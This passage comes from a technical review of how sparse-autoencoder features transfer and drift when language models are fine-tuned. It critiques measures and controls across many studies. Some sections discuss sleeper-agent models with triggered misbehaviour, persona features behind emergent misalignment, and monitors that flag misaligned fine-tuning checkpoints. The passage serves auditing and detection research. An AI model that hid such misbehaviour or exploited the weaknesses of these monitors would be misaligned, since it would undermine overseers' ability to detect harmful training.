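A variance explained of −10.27 is an FVU of 11.27, so even without the outliers, the reconstruction's squared error was about eleven times that of always predicting the mean. Almost half of the features in the Gemma dictionary were inactive on the base model, and nearly all of those became active on the Python model. The newly active features that were sampled fired very weakly, never above 1.1, as one would expect if a shift in the activations had pushed many pre-activations slightly over the threshold.

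The Mistral result depends on the measure used. The FVU rose by almost a third, from 0.32 to 0.42, while the increase in loss caused by the SAE hardly changed. The two measures also conflict across base models, as the Gemma SAE explained far more variance than the Mistral SAE but increased the loss more than three times as much.

The authors also correlated each feature's activations on the base model with its activations on the tuned model, token by token. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the sampled Gemma features stayed above 0.8, so some features may survive even when overall reconstruction collapses. The authors caution that these high correlations could be noise, and they did not check what the features meant.

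We can't tell from two models what determines whether an SAE transfers to a fine-tuned model. The Python model was two rounds of training away from the model the SAE was trained on, while the mathematics model was only one round away. This is because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, on which Kissane and colleagues had already seen base SAEs fail. The test also covered only one layer per model and didn't measure the effect of data shift, although people will mostly use a Python model on Python code.

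Lighter fine-tuning seems to do less harm. *SAE-FD* (2026) trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on eight tasks in a row with LoRA and checked a frozen SAE after each. Variance explained fell gradually to 90.29%. The paper attributes 4.36 percentage points of the unexplained variance to fine-tuning and calls this marginal. However, FVU rose from about 5.4% before the first task to 9.7%, an increase in error of about four-fifths.

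Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, used a different test and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Prasanth K tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's, and gave the old SAE only the difference. Across six layers and four adapter sizes, the length of the error divided by the length of the difference ranged from 1.13 to 2.46, which is worse than the 1 an SAE would score by outputting only zeros.

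This is weak evidence of how the SAE performs on the tuned model's full activations, because a difference vector, like the steering vectors of Mayne and colleagues, lacks the component that all activations share.

Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on the differences and found that their directions barely resembled the old ones, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.071. The paper compares this with an expected value near zero for random directions, but that value applies to a single pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would be about 0.07, so the new directions are no closer to the old dictionary than random ones would be. This could mean that the new SAEs learned new features, or that their features hardly moved from their random starting point.

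### How much comes from the text and how much from the weights

Let $F(m, d)$ be the FVU of a frozen SAE when model $m$ reads text $d$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The total deterioration splits into two parts:

$$F(1,1) - F(0,0) = \underbrace{F(0,1) - F(0,0)}_{\text{data shift}} + \underbrace{F(1,1) - F(0,1)}_{\text{model shift}} .$$

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the three terms needed for this. They used six base models and their chat versions, with two base models from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In each base model, they trained a separate TopK SAE at roughly 35, 55 and 75% of the network's depth, each with 65,536 features and $k = 100$, on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then ran each SAE on activations from the base model reading pretraining text, the base model reading chat transcripts, and the chat model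 reading chat transcripts.

Switching to chat text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so the change in text accounted for most of the deterioration.

The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points. They add up to the stated total of 7 to 8%, but relative increases this small would compound to almost the same total. They are probably percentage points, because the paper plots FVU on axes that reach 0.30 or 0.35. A relative rise of 5% on an FVU of 0.20 would be a change of 0.01, hardly enough for Qwen2.5 to stand out as the family that degraded least. If they are percentage points, an SAE with an FVU of 0.20 on the model it was trained on would have an FVU of 0.27 or 0.28 on the chat model, more than a third higher.

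Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models with chat text, as a ceiling on performance. The reused SAEs did about 9% worse than these. That gap is larger than the 7 to 8% they had lost relative to their performance on the base models with the original text, so chat text must be slightly easier to reconstruct for an SAE trained on it, and a comparison with the old model on old text understates the loss from reuse. The true gap may be wider still, because the chat SAEs had only 0.5 billion training tokens, against 2 billion for the base SAEs.

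The split also depends on the order of the two changes. One could change the weights first and the text second:

$$F(1,1) - F(0,0) = \big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big] .$$

The two versions agree only if the new weights have the same effect on both kinds of text. The FVU results do not include $F(1,0)$, the chat model on pretraining text, so the 2 to 3% is the effect of the new weights on chat transcripts. If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model handles conversations, its effect on an ordinary web page would be smaller. Narrow fine-tuning could instead have a larger effect on pretraining text, as with the Python model, where reconstruction collapsed on text the SAE had been trained on.

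Qwen2.5 was the exception. Its SAEs did almost as well on the chat model as on the base model. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining, which would make the shift from chat tuning smaller. They did not test this explanation.

Image models show the same dependence on how far the new data lies from the old. CLIP is a model that places images and captions in one shared space. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* compares three configurations: the base model with a general-purpose SAE, a LoRA-adapted model with the same SAE, and the adapted model with an SAE trained for the new domain. Reusing the general SAE became unreliable as the target images differed more from those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Reconstruction error, sparsity, dictionary use, how well features separated the classes,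 and classifier accuracy after splicing all worsened.

Retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss. Because the retrained SAE matched both the model and the images, this result does not show which mismatch caused the loss. The study also found that scores based on a feature's strongest examples can overrate the feature under distribution shift, because it may start to fire on many classes while its top examples still look consistent.

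*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that concept activations in CLIP changed only slightly under prompt-based adaptation. That method learns extra inputs and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so it is a gentler intervention than LoRA, and the two findings are compatible.

### Updating one dictionary along two paths

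A rise in FVU shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the features involved. To identify them, Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE on each combination of model and data (stage-wise diffing) and measured how much each feature's direction changed. Every copy starts from the same dictionary, so feature 500 in one copy corresponds to feature 500 in another, and the cosine similarity between their directions measures the change.

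They updated the dictionary along two paths, both ending with the new model and the new data. The data-first path trains the SAE on the old model with the new data, then switches to the new model. The model-first path trains it on the new model with the old data, then switches to the new data. Any rotation during the second step therefore comes from the model on the data-first path and from the data on the model-first path.

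Bricken and colleagues looked for features that changed direction in the second step of both paths. On the data-first path, the second step changes the model, and a feature that only adapts to unfamiliar text stays still because it has already adapted. On the model-first path, the second step changes the data, and a feature that only follows a general drift in the weights stays still. The remaining features should be those that respond to the new model's behaviour on the new data.

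They tried this on their sleeper agents. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the strongest examples for each and flagged 12% as related to the trained behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. Some of the flagged features were clearly related to it, since steering with one of them produced the misbehaviour without the trigger. The shares were 17% and 4% for a model with a second, subtler misbehaviour, and 8% and 4% for a larger model with that same misbehaviour.

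The control experiment makes these percentages hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the misbehaving model with an ordinary pretrained one, which had no trained misbehaviour to find. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, against 3% of a random sample, which made the control look more suspicious than the misbehaving model.

The features in the control had turned less, mostly fired on single words from the new text, and never produced the behaviour when used for steering. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, and they recommend confirming its candidates by steering. The control was demanding because the pretrained model was also new to chat-formatted text, so any feature for that format could turn as well.

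False positives can also arise if fine-tuning rotates the whole representation, which would change every feature's direction without changing its meaning. Another possible source is that the two paths produce separate dictionaries for the same model and data, and a feature need not develop identically in both. Some unrelated features appeared in both the real case and the control, which suggests that their directions tended to change regardless of the new data and model.

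### What the average leaves out

An SAE with lower FVU can be worse for a given task. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower FVU and L0 on average than SAEs for the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text. The two sets also used activations from different models, so the SAEs may not account for the whole difference in detection.

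Part of the reason lies in how the average works. If one divides the variance into groups, by token or by direction, the FVU is

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_g s_g\, \text{FVU}_g ,$$

where $s_g$ is the share of the variance in group $g$. A group with a small share barely counts, however badly the SAE handles it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a language model's activations, because the model produces a few enormous values in a handful of dimensions, often at the first token. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. The total-variance figure understated the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about 890.

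This suggests another explanation for the Qwen2.5 result of Galichin and colleagues. They excluded start- and end-of-text markers from their SAE training, which would help with Llama 3.1 8B, where the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3% once the first position is removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance. At that share, a deterioration of 7.5 points in all the other directions would raise the overall FVU by only about 0.02 points, and the SAE would seem to transfer perfectly. Delisle and Tan used different text and took most of their activations from the middle block, so the shares in the transfer experiment may have been less extreme. Recomputing the FVU without the dominant direction would show which explanation is right. If the SAE transfers because Qwen was pretrained on conversations, the recomputed FVU should stay flat.

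Rare tokens can distort the average in either direction. Suppose that 0.2% of tokens are outliers whose squared distance from the mean is 1,000 times that of an ordinary token. These outliers account for two-thirds of the variance. An SAE with an FVU of 0.30 on ordinary tokens would score 0.10 overall if it reconstructed the outliers perfectly and 0.77 if it missed them entirely. Filtering out the outliers gives the correct figure for ordinary text, 0.30, but doesn't measure reconstruction of the newlines and opening markers, where the old SAEs of Kissane and colleagues failed.

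Rare features have the opposite problem, because they barely affect the averages and no filter fixes that. If a concept appears in one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, the FVU rises by only 0.00001 when fine-tuning stops its feature from firing altogether. That is 5,000 times less than the data shift that Galichin and colleagues measured, if their figure is in percentage points. The spliced loss would also barely change, since even a full unit of extra loss wherever the concept appears would raise the average by only 0.0001. In the first experiment of Bricken and colleagues, 12% of 169 features is about 20, out of a dictionary of 256,000.

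## How individual features drift while reconstruction stays good

An SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well even when it uses different features to do so. Detecting this change requires running both models on the same text and comparing which features fire at each token.

### The explained ratio and the overlap of active features

Galichin and colleagues made this comparison on 10 million tokens of pretraining text, with the same SAEs and model pairs as in their reconstruction tests. They kept only the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across models). On these tokens they computed two ratios. One is the explained ratio,

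$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. The denominator is the error of using the base activation as a substitute for the chat activation. A value below 1 means that the SAE captures some of what changed. The measured values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

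The explained ratio falls below 1 fairly easily on these tokens. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)$ times their squared length. This is 0.2 times the squared length at the filter's limit of $c = 0.9$, and more for every other token in the sample. Any SAE whose squared error is less than a fifth of the squared length therefore has a ratio below 1. The ratio mostly shows that the old SAE still reconstructs the tokens that moved furthest.

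The other ratio measures the overlap between the set of features that fire on the base model, $F_{\text{base}}$, and the set that fire on the chat model, $F_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs use 100 features per token, so the two models share about 18 of them at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

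Galichin and colleagues conclude from the two ratios that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features in new contexts and doesn't need to create new ones. A simpler explanation is that old SAEs transfer because fine-tuning barely changes the activations, but this explanation is incomplete if the SAEs also work where the activations differ. A case study of how a chat model refuses harmful requests supports the reuse hypothesis, since old features that had become active in this new context influenced the refusals.

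The overlap figures support a weaker conclusion. Galichin and colleagues reason that a low overlap means either that the SAE represents the chat model poorly or that the model now uses different features, and they reject the first explanation because FVU rose so little. But FVU is averaged over all tokens in chat transcripts, while the overlap is measured on the most divergent tokens in pretraining text. The overlap could also be low because some features fire wrongly but their directions still add up to roughly the right vector. The paper doesn't report the overlap for the other 83 to 87% of tokens, or for activations displaced by the same distance in a random direction.

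Even if fine-tuning really changes which features fire, their labels may no longer be right. Suppose a feature labelled "sarcasm" starts to fire on sincere questions after fine-tuning. Someone who checks the text will find no sarcasm and count a false positive. But if the fine-tuned model is about to answer sarcastically, the feature correctly reflects a change in the model. If the answer is sincere, the feature has misfired or now represents something else. The feature's precision therefore depends on whether its label describes the text or the model's own state, and labels written from examples of pretraining text rarely distinguish the two.

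### Similar activations with different features

Chopra compared raw activations with feature activations during fine-tuning. Chopra trained a separate copy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks, updating all the weights. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing structured calls to software tools. Each task had 2,000 training examples, except tool calling, which had 50. Chopra then computed the cosine similarity between the old and new models' activations at every token of 100 test examples per task, or 13 for tool calling.

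The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope 2* and were trained on the instruction-tuned model, so they matched the model at the start of the experiment. The drift therefore measures only the effect of task training, not of the larger change from a base model to a chat model. The table gives the similarities at the end of training for SAEs with 262,144 features each.

| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
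|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Much of the drift came early. On MultiNLI, feature similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples, more than half of its total decline. For the other two tasks with 2,000 examples, an even larger share of the decline came early.

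Raw similarity also predicts feature similarity poorly. At layer 22, the tool-calling model's activations had moved slightly more than the WildJailbreak model's (raw similarity 0.976 against 0.980), but its features had moved much less (feature similarity 0.873 against 0.707). So the direction of a change must matter as well as its size, although the tool-calling figures are rough because they come from only 13 test examples.

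Chopra describes the low feature similarity as hidden semantic drift. Part of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 may instead come from the way cosine similarity works. Suppose that every activation is the sum of a fixed mean $\mu$ and a remainder $v$ perpendicular to it, that $\mu$ holds a share $s$ of the squared length, and that fine-tuning changes only the direction of $v$, to $v'$. Then

$$\cos(x, x') = s + (1-s)\cos(v, v').$$

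If the shared mean makes up 80% of an activation's squared length, a raw cosine similarity of 0.96 means that the remainders, after subtracting the mean, have a similarity of only 0.8. The whole activation has turned by 16 degrees and the remainder by 37. The remainder distinguishes one token from another, and the features mainly respond to it because the encoder's biases largely cancel the shared mean.

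If the share were 91%, the formula would give 0.56 for the remainder, and the gap would disappear. Chopra doesn't report the share, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the raw similarity would show its actual size.

Threshold crossings can widen the gap further, because a feature's activation drops to zero when it slips just below its threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 3 and ten features have pre-activations of 6, ten have 3.2, and five have 2.9. If five of the features at 3.2 fall to 2.9 while the five at 2.9 rise to 3.2, the cosine similarity between the pre-activations before and after the change is 0.999, but the similarity between the feature activations is only 0.89.

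Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured such crossings without any fine-tuning in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-2 a text and a paraphrase of it, and checked whether the TopK SAE features that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. Among the features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a paraphrase changes the words and some features detect particular words. But the much higher loss rate near the cut-off suggests that many features dropped out because they were only just above it. Many of the changes behind a feature overlap of 0.5 after fine-tuning could be of this kind.

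Huang and colleagues also found that better reconstruction can go with less reliable features. When they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, the reconstruction error fell, but so did the chance that a rare feature (one that fires on 0.5 to 5% of tokens) survived paraphrasing, from 0.645 to 0.497. The number of features in the dictionary made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average, and more active features went with higher sensitivity. The results may be compatible, because JumpReLU SAEs don't fix how many features can be active at once, and Tian and colleagues did not single out rare features. Even so, the results mean that the amount of drift measured depends partly on the SAE used.

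Chopra's experiment lacks a comparison with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drift reflects new computation and how much any change of that size would cause. This doesn't show that the drift is spurious.

### Which features change

Chopra also tried to identify the affected features. For each task and layer, Chopra found the main directions in which activations changed, pushed the old activations along each by a typical amount, and recorded which features switched on or off. The largest direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17 to 33% at layer 22. Chopra subtracted the average change before this analysis, so it would miss a constant offset, which could make features misfire on all text.

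Many of the features that flipped had labels unrelated to the task. At layer 22, features about code were the largest group for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. They made up four of the 10 flipped features examined for MultiNLI (40%) and five of the 20 for GSM8K (25%). These would be good candidates for misfiring, but the samples are small because Chopra looked up only the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusual direction.

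This selection also weakens Chopra's conclusion that safety training mostly affects early layers. Chopra bases this on the 30 features that flipped at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. With ten features per direction, these totals only reflect that the analysis found three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, measured how concentrated the drift is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and ran the same SAE at layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, about 70 times what they would have if the change were spread evenly across the SAE's 28,672 features. An auditor who read only those 100 would still miss three-quarters of the change.

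Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, while zeroing random features did little harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes features tied to the skill being trained, but the control is too weak to show this. The most-changed features probably fire strongly on mathematics, whereas most randomly chosen features rarely fire on it. Zeroing strongly active features would probably hurt the model even if fine-tuning had not changed them. A fairer control would zero unchanged features that are just as active on the same problems.

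A second result is more informative about calibration. Zhang and colleagues put worked LIMO solutions into the prompt of the model before fine-tuning, leaving its weights unchanged. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among those that changed most under fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for one of health conversations. There is no reason to expect an offset or rotation caused by new weights to pick out the features that respond to worked examples, so the overlap suggests that many of the shifted features reflect the model approaching problems differently. However, features that are very active on mathematics could top both lists because they have more room to change, so this control should also match features by activity.

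The size of the shifts also helped predict how much accuracy a model would lose in each subject area. Zhang and colleagues scored the areas by how strongly worked examples from each one affected the features expected to shift, then compared the scores with the loss of accuracy after training on LIMO. For Qwen, accuracy fell by 9.8% in engineering and 0.19% in law. The correlation between score and loss was above 0.7 in all three models, but the researchers computed it only on the areas with the largest and smallest losses, which tends to raise a correlation.

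The paper assumes throughout that a feature still represents a similar concept after fine-tuning. It cites *Gemma Scope* for this, but the transfer test in *Gemma Scope* measured only FVU and spliced loss.

### Persona features under harmful fine-tuning

The best-tested cases of drift come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data goes on to misbehave broadly. Wang and colleagues studied this in GPT-4o. They ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation rose after this training, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features stood out because adding their directions made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, and several others were related to sarcasm.

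On pretraining text, the toxic persona feature fires most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. After harmful fine-tuning, it became more active on ordinary questions such as "hey I feel bored". Its label still seems to describe the model's behaviour, although these new firings are false positives when judged against the text alone. Steering with the feature's direction pushes the model towards the kind of character the label describes, and removing the direction makes the fine-tuned model less harmful. The feature also fires strongly on prompts that try to make a model adopt a harmful persona.

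The change in this feature separated every aligned model in the comparison from every misaligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, though these models still scored zero for misalignment. Models began to misbehave at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise could reflect misbehaviour too rare for the evaluation to catch, or the feature could have begun to fire without affecting the answers. Sampling far more answers from the 5% models would help distinguish these explanations.

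In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal and for the assistant's identity fell.

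Only 7 to 27% of features changed at all on the 44 prompts used to measure change, but the rest weren't necessarily stable. A feature that never fires on those prompts in either model has a measured change of exactly zero, so the figure is probably close to the share of features that fired on them.

Most of the features that changed most were unrelated to alignment and represented things such as the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues used the features' labels to choose 126 that seemed likely to cause misalignment, and 25 of them did when added to a well-behaved model. One of them, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% for fine-tuning. The size of a feature's change did not correlate with its effect under steering.

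As a control, the researchers also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of most-changed features. The average misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for those chosen by label. Both groups had changed a lot, so the difference comes from the labels, which still carried information about what the directions do in a fine-tuned model. But the labels were far from reliable, since four out of five features chosen by label did not cause misalignment.

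*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides similar evidence using directions found without relying on individual SAE features. Removing a small set of these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. The experiment used a single model, but it supports the view that harmful training acts through something the model already had.

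A direction that a model reuses after fine-tuning may not keep its old meaning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, a persona feature might fire more often because the model no longer clearly distinguishes toxic characters from others, and a high activation would be weaker evidence of a toxic character. One could check this by asking the fine-tuned model to play kind and cruel characters and measuring whether the feature still separates them.

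### Feature drift as a predictor of misalignment

If drift in a frozen SAE reliably reflected changes in behaviour, it should help detect misaligned models. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this drift with other descriptions of the same change in activations. They saved checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at regular points during LoRA training, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. For each description, they trained a predictor on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others, 217 of them dangerous.

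The paper's own method measures movement along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. These directions come from giving the original model contrasting instructions.

| Description of the change | Dangerous copies missed | Safe copies flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven main directions of change in the training runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
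| Length of the change in the mean activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Frozen SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The SAE did worse than a single number, the length of the change. This is weaker evidence against feature drift as a warning sign than it seems, because the SAE was very weak. It had 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, too few for the large dictionary that makes SAEs useful, and it took only a few seconds to train.

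The researchers also averaged the activations over 115 prompts before encoding them. Because of the firing rule, this gives a different result from encoding each prompt's activations and then averaging the codes. A feature that fires strongly on only two of the prompts may not fire on the average of all of them. The predictor also had to learn from 256 inputs with 156 training examples per model, which raises the risk of overfitting, whereas the trait method had seven inputs.

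Wang and colleagues got much better results with one feature from a large SAE, but their comparison isn't fair either, because they chose the feature for its control over misalignment in the same group of models they then used it to separate. A fair test would choose features from a large SAE on some datasets and evaluate them on others, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their traits.

Their study clearly shows that drift can be large without being harmful. In a further experiment, they trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, giving one model dangerous answers and the other sensible ones. The sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far along the trait directions as the dangerous ones did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet across all four models, training on sensible answers led to misalignment rates below 0.5%, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for dangerous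 answers. The amount of drift alone would therefore be a poor warning sign of misalignment.

They also found a close parallel to a feature with an outdated threshold. When they applied predictors fitted on LoRA runs to fully fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, so the scores still ranked dangerous copies above safe ones fairly well. But at the old alarm threshold, the predictors missed about 22% of the dangerous copies.

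### Telling a changed model from a wrong label

Counting the tokens where a feature fires in the fine-tuned model but not in the original one can't show whether the new firings reflect a real change or are misfires. The tests below all start from those tokens and would give different results in the two cases.

| Test | If the feature reports a changed model | If the feature misfires |
|---|---|---|
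| Read a random sample of the new firings | They occur where the model's behaviour has changed | They are scattered over unrelated text |
| Measure how far they are above the threshold | Many are well above it | Most are just above it |
| Compare prompts on which the fine-tuned model does and doesn't show the labelled behaviour | The feature fires more on the former | It fires about equally on both |
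| Subtract the feature's contribution at those tokens only | The labelled behaviour weakens | Little changes |
| Instruct the original model to behave in the new way | The feature fires there too | It stays silent |

A feature may also have taken on a new meaning. Its new firings would be strong and share a clear context, but not the one in its label, and subtracting its contribution would change some other behaviour. This case is easy to mistake for a correct report if one checks only that the firings are consistent. To detect it, the person or model judging the new firings should describe them before seeing the old label.

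The first test needs a random sample because a feature's strongest examples can mislead, as the study of LoRA-adapted CLIP models found. The check should also run both models on examples of the labelled concept, because a feature can start firing in new places while firing in fewer of its old ones.

Subtracting a feature only where it has newly fired is more informative than ordinary steering. Adding a direction everywhere shows what it can do to the model, but a persona direction may be able to cause misbehaviour even in a model that never uses it. Wang and colleagues' subtraction experiment is closer to this targeted test, since it reduced misbehaviour that fine-tuning had already produced. But they subtracted the direction at every token, so the result can't show which of the feature's individual firings were correct.

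## Telling real feature drift from measurement noise

New firings are worth interpreting only if the measured drift would not have appeared anyway. Chopra froze the SAE, but many researchers retrain it, train a new one or train a joint dictionary on both models, and any of these can produce apparent drift in a model that has hardly changed. Even with a frozen SAE, the measurement covers only one fine-tuning run, and a second run might give a different result.

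### Retraining an SAE moves its features

A common way to follow features through training is to fit an SAE at each saved checkpoint, initializing each one from the previous checkpoint's SAE. Xu, Huang and colleagues did this for the pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). Each SAE starts with its predecessor's features in the same order, and later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the original training steps. They found that many feature directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled.

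At each step in such a chain, the model changes, but the SAE also gets more training, which can move its directions even if the model stays the same. A dictionary can keep changing long after its reconstruction error has levelled off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but dictionaries trained from different random seeds kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs.

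The measure used by Xu and colleagues can't distinguish real feature drift from measurement noise. They compared each direction with its own final position, so the similarity must reach 1 at the last checkpoint. A direction that moved at random would also approach its final position gradually.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of files released with an anonymous paper, includes a control that retrains the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. Any feature movement in this control comes from retraining. The files cover supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with SAEs that have 7,168 features and take 896-dimensional activations.

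At layer 18, retraining alone reproduced 95.1% of the apparent drift in JumpReLU SAEs. Some features never fire, so they receive no training signal and don't move, which lowers the average movement. Correcting for these features reduces the share to 91.3%.

The remaining 8.7% is easy to underestimate. Suppose that retraining moves a unit-length direction $d$ by $r$, the change in the model moves it by $m$, and the two movements are unrelated. For small movements,

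$$1 - \cos(d, d') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2 .$$

One can therefore subtract the null result from the measured drift if both use one minus the cosine, but not if both use angles. If the 91.3% share was computed from one minus the cosine, the movement caused by the model is still about 30% as long as the total movement. The 91.3% is also an average, so a few features may have moved much further than retraining explains.

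According to the release, the repeated seeds cover the fitting of the SAE but not the fine-tuning, so the result describes one sequence of checkpoints. The result also excludes layer 23, where no SAE reconstructed the activations acceptably, and a set of BatchTopK SAEs whose threshold had received no gradient. The files contain decoder directions from four real chains and four null chains at layer 18, which allow a stricter test. Movement caused by the model should point the same way in all the real chains and differ from any movement common to the null chains.

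The stage-wise diffing of Bricken and colleagues also retrains the SAE at every stage, so it needs the same control.

### Different seeds produce different features

Training a new SAE for each model doesn't help, because the features it learns depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the seed. The order of features is arbitrary in an SAE trained from scratch, so they matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

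Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. So if a new SAE for a fine-tuned model is compared with an old one, most features could seem to have changed even if the fine-tuning had no effect.

Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One detected definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and their similarity was only 0.27. An auditor could easily conclude that the model had lost its feature for legal language.

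The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features recurred with a new seed in SAEs with 512 features, but only 54.5% did in SAEs with 32,768, which also used twice as many active features per token. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$ and measured the share of features that recurred in all three SAEs. It was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and about 3% at $k = 256$. Most of the dictionary was inactive at $k = 256$, but even among features that fired regularly, only 16% recurred.

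They also checked whether features with similar directions fired on the same tokens. At the two lower settings, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. A drift study that matches features between separately trained SAEs should include this check, since features with similar decoder directions may fire on different tokens.

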